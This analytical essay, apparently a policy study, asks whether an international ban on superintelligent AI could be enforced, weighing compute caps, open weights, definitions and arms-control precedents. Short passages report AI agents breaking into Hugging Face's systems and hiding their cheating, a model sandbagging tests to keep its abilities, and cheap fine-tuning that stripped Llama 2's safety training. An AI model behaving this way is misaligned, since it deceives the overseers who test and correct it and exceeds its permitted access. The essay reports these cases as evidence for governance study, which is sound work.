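A drug ban can be worth having even if many people evade it, because the harm is roughly proportional to how much people use. Suppose a legal drug would do 100 units of harm a year. A ban that stops 70% of use leaves 30 units, and the black market adds 25 through violence, prison and contaminated doses. The total is 55, so the ban prevents almost half the harm. The 25 is debatable, but continued use alone wouldn't make the ban a failure.

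Small leaks in a ban matter much more when a single violator can harm everyone, as with smallpox. The disease was declared eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus. In 2014 a scientist clearing a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of it, and tests showed that at least two held live virus. Two vials are a negligible fraction of the smallpox that once existed, but a release from one of them could have started an epidemic.

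Suppose several groups try to make something this dangerous, and a ban stops each with the same probability, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds.

| Groups that try | Ban stops 70% | Ban stops 99% | Ban stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |

A ban as effective as Prohibition at its best would almost certainly fail if ten groups tried to build dangerous AI. Even a ban that stopped 99% of attempts would probably fail against a hundred groups. If ten groups tried every year for 20 years, a ban that stopped 99.9% of attempts would still have about an 18% chance of letting at least one through.

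Real attempts aren't independent. A single flaw in the inspections could let several groups through, and one arrest might scare off the rest. A leaky ban could also delay the technology, which would be valuable if scientists used the time to make it safer. But for anyone who believes that one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, the record of drug and alcohol bans is discouraging, even if those bans did more good than harm.

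The table also shows why ease of entry matters for this kind of ban. If the ban stops 99% of attempts, cutting the number of groups from 100 to 3 reduces the chance of disaster from 63% to 3%. With 100 groups, the ban would have to stop about 99.97% of attempts to keep the risk at 3%.

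## Ease of entry into advanced AI

The impossibility argument's second premise is that too many actors can build dangerous AI for any agreement to bind them all. Dasdan accordingly rates the barriers to entry as low, but that rating is much more accurate for some newcomers than for others. Frontier developers, which train models about as capable as the world's best, need resources that only a handful of companies have. Followers, which reproduce the best model of a year ago, need far fewer resources. Copiers, who run or alter models that others have published, need very few.

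### What each entrant needs

Until this month, outsiders had to guess how much compute it takes to train a frontier model, because the leading companies treat the figure as a trade secret. On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. Its most capable models may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), supposes that Claude Fable 5 could have needed three times as much.

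Nvidia's H100 chip, the standard unit for measuring computing power, can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations would take about 16,000 H100s running for 90 days. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost roughly $70 million. The chips and their cooling would draw about 23 megawatts, as much power as 19,000 American homes use.

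A follower can use methods that have improved in the meantime. By one estimate, such improvements cut the necessary compute by a factor of six in a typical year. After a year at that rate, 2,700 H100s could do the job in the same 90 days for $12 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 chips in less than two months for about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries and all earlier experiments.

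Someone copying an advanced AI model can start by downloading its weights, if they are public. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing startup Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At half a byte per weight, the file is 1.4 terabytes, which a fast home connection could download in a little over three hours. About 18 H100 chips have enough memory to run the model.

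| | Frontier developer | Follower | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for the final training run | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | None |
| H100s | 16,000 | 2,700 | 18 |
| Power | 23 megawatts | 4 megawatts | 25 kilowatts |
| Rent for chips | $70 million | $12 million | $900 a day |
| Staff | Hundreds or thousands | About 200 | One or a few |
| Time, including research | Years | Perhaps a year | Days |
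| Actors able to do it now | 5 to 10 | About 20 | Many thousands |

The last three rows are rough estimates. The research group Epoch AI counts five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Moonshot is close behind them in ability, and a few other Chinese companies might catch up. The followers include the other serious Chinese developers, Amazon, and a few firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

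The table understates the cost of frontier development because the rent covers only the final training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which could in principle perform 10^26 operations in less than a day. The companies also use their chips to serve customers and to run experiments to learn how to train the next model.

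Most of the billions spent on advanced AI go toward finding out how to build it. Someone who already knew how could train a comparable model for much less, and the knowledge can spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and theft. This is a reason to expect more entrants than the leading companies' spending suggests.

### Where the chips come from

Frontier developers and followers both need thousands of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. The first bottleneck in the supply chain is lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. ASML, the machines' only supplier, sold 44 of them in 2024 at around $200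 million each. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

TSMC makes the great majority of advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories but much less of this business. A new factory costs $20 billion or more and takes years to build. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Together, the American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could therefore stop most countries from getting new AI chips.

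China is the exception. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older lithography machines and prints the same layer several times to get fine enough lines, which is slower and spoils more chips. China also has trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but that it had not yet produced a working chip. China is still more exposed than the United States to supply chain disruptions, according to research summarized by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

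But 200,000 chips are more than enough to train one frontier model. If each did 40% of the work of an H100, together they would equal 80,000 H100s, five times as many as the 10^26 run needs. The bottlenecks limit how many experiments China can run and how many customers it can serve. They can't stop China from training a frontier model, so a ban would need its consent.

Smuggling adds to China's supply. Stewart reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $31,000 per H100, $3 billion buys 96,000 chips, enough for about six simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Companies worldwide are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so a leak of less than 1% is enough to supply a frontier developer. Huawei also used deception to obtain more than two million chip dies from TSMC, going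 through another company that concealed who the customer was.

Smuggling chips in small lots isn't enough to create a frontier developer, because someone still has to gather thousands of chips and power them. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rival states can probably see one another's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

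Stopping chip production wouldn't remove existing chips, which can run for years. Epoch AI estimates that most of them are probably outside the frontier companies, so a government that wanted to know who could train a large model would also have to look at cloud companies and many other owners.

### How better methods lower the barrier

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, by improving the model's design, choosing better data, or wasting fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of ability, then compares how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same level. It estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate by Ho and others was closer to threefold.

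If the computation needed for a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years (10^26 / 6²) and about 4.6 × 10^23 in three (10^26 / 6³).

A compute cap forbids training runs above a fixed number of operations. Today's frontier models take far more computation to train than a cap of 10^24 operations, the figure in the MIRI draft, would allow. But within about two and a half years, anyone could train an equally capable model without exceeding the cap, which is a serious problem for this kind of limit.

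It also makes cheating harder to detect. At 40% of full speed, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored can perform about 4 × 10^23 operations a year, so the 10^26 run would take 250 years. After three years of sixfold annual improvement, it would take 14 months. The owner would be breaking the ban, but no inspector would visit the site.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement.

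| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s after three years | Years until the model fits under a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 14 months | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 9 years | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 31 years | 6.6 |
| 1.5 times | 3.0 × 10^25 | 74 years | 11.4 |

Even in the first row, 16 chips might not have enough memory to train a very large model, so the owner would need a method that works with a smaller one. The sixfold yearly drop is also an average, and it may not hold for every ability.

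Kaplan's disclosure suggests that outsiders may have underestimated the pace of efficiency gains. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models were typically too high, and that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in ability. If Anthropic needed less compute than people thought to reach the same abilities, its methods must be more efficient than they assumed. On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss some powerful models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

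backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, known as Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the theory that inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the advances helps cheats. A commenter drew the more limited conclusion that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause can't last as long. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If superintelligence takes 10^28 operations with today's methods, a cap has more time than the table suggests, since the table only covers models as capable as today's best. But nobody knows the number.

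### Training costs and running costs

The cost of *running* AI has fallen even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that far exceeds the average (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

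Using 13 in the calculation for training would be a mistake, because a developer can deliberately spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run. Prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone make running models only about three times as efficient each year.

Running costs matter most for copiers. A model that is cheaper to run is useful to more people, and someone with a fixed number of chips can run more copies of it. Suppose an AI agent that does research costs $100 a day to run. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, the same work would cost about $8 a day after one year and 59 cents after two. A small group that couldn't afford to train a model could then afford to run thousands of agents, and might use them to look for better training methods.

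### Would a ban slow this down?

A ban would close some of the laboratories that make AI more efficient, so the sixfold improvement might not continue. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies test ideas on models of increasing size, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If nobody could run the larger tests, many ideas would stay unproven.

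Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that gains from better algorithms depend on scale. They ran small training experiments with and without the main innovations of the previous decade, and the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Earlier research had estimated the gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, a design whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. This evidence suggests that methods for small models have improved much more slowly than methods for large ones, and that someone with 16 hidden chips would gain less than the table implies.

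But the Google team that invented the transformer in 2017 didn't need a large laboratory. They trained the largest version in three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips. A limit on compute alone would not have stopped them, and the next such idea could also come from a small experiment. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training.

Followers can also train their models on the answers of a better model, a technique called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. If a ban stopped the leaders, followers would have no better model to copy once they caught up, so their progress would slow.

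However, if a ban left today's models available, people could use them to work on algorithms. McCandlish expects AI's growing role in that research to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a milder measure, which would let companies use only 15% of their compute for research on new abilities. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by only a year. A ban should cause a longer delay, though nobody has measured how much longer, because it would make the research a crime and break up the teams that do it.

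A ban on large training runs would probably slow the improvement without ending it. If the rate fell from sixfold to twofold a year, a cap of 10^24 would hold back today's frontier for almost seven years instead of less than three. A treaty meant to last decades would still have to lower the cap repeatedly or suppress nearly all relevant research.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A government that bans a chemical can order factories to stop making it, and the chemical already sold eventually leaks or breaks down, but model weights don't wear out. Each copy is identical to the original and works without an Internet connection, and anyone who has one can make more for almost nothing. In 2023 Meta sent its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. Meta asked websites to take it down, but people kept sharing it.

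A government could still make possession illegal and force the big hosting sites to delete the files. This would deter companies and most casual users, but it would not remove copies kept on offline hard drives, and nobody would know how many there were.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how soon an ability spreads this way by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each major open-weight model. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind when their weights came out, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before publishing its weights, only one closed model scored higher on a widely used index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

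Open models may be further behind the frontier than the average of four months that Epoch AI finds since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests that developers couldn't see in advance. Practice on the public questions may have raised open models' scores. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Most copiers can't run the largest open models on their own equipment, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

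These gaps limit how much time governments have to agree on a ban. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, and governments act as quickly as they did on the ozone hole. They took two years to get from the first report of the hole to the Montreal Protocol, which was fast for a treaty. If open-weight models gain the ability four months after the closed model, people will have been downloading it for 20 months before the ban begins. If the gap is ten months, they will have been downloading it for 14. A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would therefore have to come before a closed model shows the ability, when the case for a ban is weakest. It would also have to bind China, whose companies publish most of the best open-weight models.

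People who download an AI model can train it further. Simon Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that one chip and less than $200 were enough to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2, so that it would answer harmful requests. Adding new abilities costs more, but DeepSeek estimated that the additional training that turned V3 into R1, a much better reasoner, cost only about $294,000. If a ban starts after capable base models have been released, everyone will still have access to the part that is expensive to make.

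A late ban could still prevent superintelligence if the models already published are far from it. Building superintelligence from those models might take thousands of chips, which a coalition could control, but each new release leaves less work to do.

### CFC makers and drug makers

Like CFC makers, frontier AI developers are few, operate as legal companies at known addresses, and depend on suppliers that would mostly obey a ban. If a government shut one down, a newcomer couldn't replace it the following month the way a new drug dealer replaces one sent to prison.

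Copiers are more like drug makers, and closer to a chemist producing fentanyl than to a farmer growing poppies, because they need little space and can easily hide the result. They also have an advantage over dealers, who have to keep replacing what customers consume, because a copier's supply never runs out.

Followers are still more like CFC makers than drug makers, because it is hard to assemble 2,700 chips and four megawatts of power unnoticed. As methods improve, they will become more like drug makers. If the number of groups able to reproduce a dangerous model grew from ten to a hundred, even a ban that stopped 99% of attempts would probably fail. The second premise is therefore false for frontier models now, but already true for copying published ones. How soon it becomes true for followers depends largely on whether a ban also stops the research that makes training cheaper.

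## Drawing the line around a technology still being invented

Even if only a few companies can build dangerous AI, a ban won't restrain them unless governments agree on what it forbids. In a stag hunt, if one government considers a new model legal and another considers it a violation, the second may start racing again even though nobody meant to cheat.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) examines how enemies who can barely communicate still limit their wars. He considers why armies held back their gas in the Second World War. Allowing "some gas" would have raised many questions, such as whether an army could use it only in defense, only against soldiers, or only after a warning. Some of those rules might have been fairer, but "no gas" was the one rule each side could expect the other to think of. Schelling concludes that limits reached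 without full negotiation must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In Korea, both sides could recognize the difference between atomic weapons and all others, but they could hardly have agreed on a maximum size of atomic bomb without discussing it.

The blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* quotes Schelling making the same point about nuclear weapons. If an army may use ten, why not 11, 20 or 100? In his Nobel Prize lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) adds that by about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional explosives. Some planners thought the taboo shouldn't apply to these small weapons, but it still did, even though the line between nuclear and conventional weapons didn't match the damage they could do.

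Negotiators who set a numerical limit also have to agree on how to measure it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic readings, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the Americans had misjudged how Soviet rock transmitted shock waves. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better measurements.

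A law can define banned AI by the harm it could cause, by what it can do, or by what goes into making it. None of these gives a line as clear as the wartime rule "no gas". The closest equivalent would be "no training", but that would also outlaw harmless software such as new spam filters.

### Defining AI by the disaster it could cause

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The second half of Sanders and Casar's definition similarly covers systems able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

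In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, objects that a ban defined by extinction can't apply until everyone is dead. Laws usually apply before the harm occurs. Under European data protection law, for example, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen anything. Hernandez wants an AI ban to name dangerous abilities in advance, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help or systematically deceive people, and to punish companies for building systems with those abilities, regardless of intent.

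Taken literally, the objection doesn't apply to either text. Both cover what an AI *could* do, so a court needn't wait for the disaster. But the court would have to decide whether an untested system could overthrow a government. If experts put the chance at 5%, that is ample reason to stop the project, but no criminal court would convict on it. The definition would therefore miss most of the projects that worry its supporters, because their danger would be serious but unproven. A nervous regulator could make the opposite mistake and ban a harmless model because nobody can prove it safe.

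Another reply is that courts routinely handle vague concepts, such as the intent that makes a killing murder. Hernandez answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial. Companies also use lawyers to find loopholes in vague rules, much as multinationals legally cut their taxes. The European Union's AI Act already bans selling or using some kinds of AI, such as systems that manipulate people into harming themselves, but it doesn't ban developing them and relies mostly on fines.

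Hernandez's model is nuclear arms control, which uses exact figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These figures are a weaker precedent than they look, because they are the amounts that international inspectors try to detect if they go missing, and a state may legally own far more under inspection.

Exact rules can also fail to achieve their purpose. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 listed particular guns and military features, such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed some of the features and sold very similar rifles.

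The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids both problems by combining a broad rule with a list. It bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and also lists specific chemicals for inspectors to watch. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the poison wasn't on the list, but the broad rule covered it. Members added Novichoks to the list the following year. The MIRI draft has a similar design. Its definition of superintelligence states the purpose, but the draft relies mostly on its limits on training. Anyone who exceeds those limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the finished system could do.

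### Defining AI by its abilities

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on September 3 covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. When Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on September 23, Roll Call and Cappelletti described it as covering AI that *exceeds* human cognition. The difference matters because a system that matches people may already be on sale.

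Whether the models of late 2026 meet the definition depends on which humans they have to match, and on how many tasks. Suppose a test covers 100 kinds of mental work, and a model does better than a typical adult at 85 of them, matches a trained specialist at 50, and beats the best specialist at 10. The model qualifies easily if the law means typical adults, arguably if it means specialists, and probably not if it means the best in each field.

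The plainest reading of "match or exceed" is a comparison with ordinary people, and the best current models meet that standard. They write, translate, program and answer university-level questions better than most adults. They still fail at some things most people find easy, but under the summary's wording they need to match people only on a broad range of tasks. Reason's complaint that the bill would criminalize existing AI is therefore a fair reading of the September 3 wording. The complaint is less convincing against "exceeds", if that means exceeding experts.

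The bill's ban on precursor characteristics is broader. According to Roll Call, these include a system's capacity to modify its own functions, as well as helping to design weapons and deceiving people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems tried to hide their cheating. But a poker program also deceives people when it bluffs, and one called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019. Pluribus isn't dangerous, so the rule would have to specify which kinds of deception count.

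A test of general ability could also miss something dangerous. An AI that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything else might not meet the "broad range" test but could still design a successor that did. Models can also hide what they can do. In 2024 the testing group Apollo Research found that one model deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities.

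Even an honest test comes too late to stop anyone from building the system. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit AI by its abilities, but they chose to limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

### Defining AI by what goes into it

The MIRI draft counts FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual sums a chip performs during training.

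| What the developer does | Limit in operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model | More than 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further trains a model that predates the treaty | More than 10^23 | Forbidden |
| Trains any model | More than 10^22, but below the limits above | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Trains any model | Less than 10^22 | No permission needed |

Scher and colleagues set the top limit at 10^24 training operations, slightly below what good models used in 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24). They judged 10^24 too small to produce dangerous AI with the methods of the time, and wanted a margin because methods improve. They reason that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

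The lower limit for older models deals with AI that is already public. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations, many of them free to download. A treaty couldn't stop people from using those models, but it could stop them from making the models much more capable. DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning V3 into R1. At $2 an hour per chip, with chips running at 40% of full speed, that would have bought roughly 2 × 10^23 operations, so the limit would have blocked the training. A developer who found a way to do the same training with half the compute would be within the limit.

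The lowest limit is meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, so nobody is likely to do that by accident.

An official can check a training plan against these limits before training begins, which is impossible with a test of ability. The numbers are still arbitrary in the way that worried Schelling. A company will ask why 2 × 10^24 isn't safe if 10^24 is. The draft also provides for changing the numbers. The head of its technical body could alter them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to it. Some flexibility is unavoidable as training becomes more efficient, but each revision would reopen the bargaining.

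A compute limit also covers some specialized scientific models. ESM3, a model released in 2024 to design proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, although it can't hold a conversation or write software. The draft allows exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other uses that officials consider safe. Each exception makes the rule more sensible but a little less clear-cut, like a rule that allows "some gas" in war instead of none.

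The limit also misses any dangerous model trained with less compute. It counts only the compute used in training, but a trained model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to work on them, and a thousand copies can work together.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as steady gains, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need special chips. The draft would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and forbid the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden work. Research on specific applications, such as drug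 discovery, would stay legal.

This part of the treaty has no numerical threshold. It covers research that would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence, so officials would have to forecast how much a given piece of research would contribute. Adam, a method for adjusting a model's weights, shows how hard that would be. Its inventors tested it in 2014 on small tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and classifying film reviews. Variants of it later trained many of the largest language models. An official reviewing the paper at the time would have had to either ban research that looked harmless or allow a tool that made far more powerful AI practical.

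### The ban on editing future children

Bans on heritable genome editing came before the technology was ready, as the ban on blinding lasers nearly did. This kind of editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the child can pass the change on. Many countries let doctors edit a sick patient's cells, and some let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory. The bans draw the line at starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which is about as simple a rule as biology allows, comparable to "no gas."

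The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty in force since 1999, forbids heritable editing of human genes, though Britain and Germany never joined. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

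He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the rule in 2018. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born that year and a third child in 2019. The experiment exposed the children to risks for very little benefit. Their fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent them from infecting their children by washing the sperm, and the edits failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from the virus.

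China's rule at the time was a government guideline that carried no criminal penalty. A court convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally, found that his team had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. They suggested that it last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself. In May 2025, three organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

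Investors, however, were backing embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, announced in 2025 that it wanted to correct disease genes in embryos. Later that year the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a company in San Francisco, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would do research first and wouldn't attempt a pregnancy unless it could show that editing was safe. It had reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

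If the American rules had no effect, a company wouldn't need to look abroad. In an earlier case, the New York doctor John Zhang announced a birth in 2016 from mitochondrial replacement, which swaps a small, separate part of an egg's DNA to prevent disease. He had carried out the transfer in Mexico, beyond the reach of American regulators.

But the ban has also been easy to keep. Editing an embryo can damage its chromosomes, and all but a few couples who carry a genetic disease can instead have a clinic test several embryos and choose a healthy one. The ban would be harder to keep if editing became safe enough for rich parents to want it for taller or cleverer children.

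### Mirror life and bombs in orbit

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants.

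They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some were giving up their own plans, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working toward a mirror cell. The group thought building one would take at least a decade and a large investment.

By the end of 2025 the campaign had won voluntary commitments and held conferences in Paris and Manchester, but it had not produced a treaty. Scientists had begun to disagree about where to stop. Individual mirror molecules are harmless and might make good drugs, because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, would make them far more cheaply, but it would also be a big step toward a mirror bacterium. A ban on mirror bacteria alone would be clear but may come too late, while a ban on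 mirror ribosomes would deny drug companies a cheaper way to make these molecules.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union soon deployed a missile that could travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit, and the United States accepted that it was legal because it wouldn't complete a full orbit. Otherwise, countries have given up little by keeping the ban, since missiles on land and in submarines are easier to maintain and can usually hit a city sooner. In 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and orbit is much more useful for that than for attacking cities. Russia denied it, then vetoed a UN resolution that called on states not to develop such weapons.

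### Profits on the way to the banned thing

These bans mostly held while hardly anyone had much to gain by breaking them. The rules also had some effect, most clearly in genome editing, where they led doctors and investors to look to other countries. But none of the cases shows that a ban made in advance can stop something powerful organizations badly want.

AI also differs from embryo editing because companies earn money from each model on the way to superintelligence, whereas an embryo-editing company can't sell an edited baby until it crosses the line. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. Companies' annual spending on AI infrastructure is also about 33,000 times the $30 million behind Preventive.

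Suppose a company's project has ten stages that cost 1 each, and finishing it brings a prize of 15. A ban creates a 50% chance of losing the prize. If nothing earns money before the end, the company would spend 10 for an expected 7.5, so it never starts. Now suppose each of the first nine stages also produces something the company can sell for 2. It makes a profit of 9 on those stages whatever happens later. When it reaches the line before the last stage, it has only 1 left to spend for the same expected 7.5, so it carries on. To stop it there, the ban would need a 93% chance of taking away the prize, or a heavy penalty in addition to the loss of the prize.

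A ban could instead stop the company earlier, before it has nearly everything it needs. The MIRI draft does this, but its limit of 10^24 operations is far below the computation used to train today's leading models. Companies could keep selling those models but couldn't train replacements on the same scale, whereas the rules on edited babies never required a whole industry to give up its next product.

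## Distinguishability, and whether forbidden work can be inspected

A limit on training is little use if rivals can't tell who is exceeding it. The impossibility argument's third premise is that they can't, because forbidden AI work looks like permitted work. But the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. Dual use alone therefore can't rule out an agreement, and they attribute failures to a particular combination of two properties.

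Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell forbidden uses of a technology from permitted ones, which for weapons usually means telling military uses from civilian ones. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look closely. Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. Close inspection of a highly integrated technology also reveals information about other weapons and companies' trade secrets.

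Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes: whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, as a battleship differs from a freighter; whether its makers need different equipment and methods; whether armies and civilians keep their versions in different places; and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. A slow conversion gives other states time to notice. Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheap each additional unit is.

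They then rated 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods because the technology changed, which gave 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
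| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

The figure of one success in five overstates the evidence for a dead zone. One of the failures is motor vehicles, for which the data set lists no attempt at an agreement. Deciding which technologies belong in the dead zone also involves judgment. Biological technology since 1953 and chemical technology get identical ratings (hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones), but only biological technology is placed in the dead zone. If chemical technology were included, the dead zone would contain two agreements in six cases, and one of those agreements has intrusive inspections.

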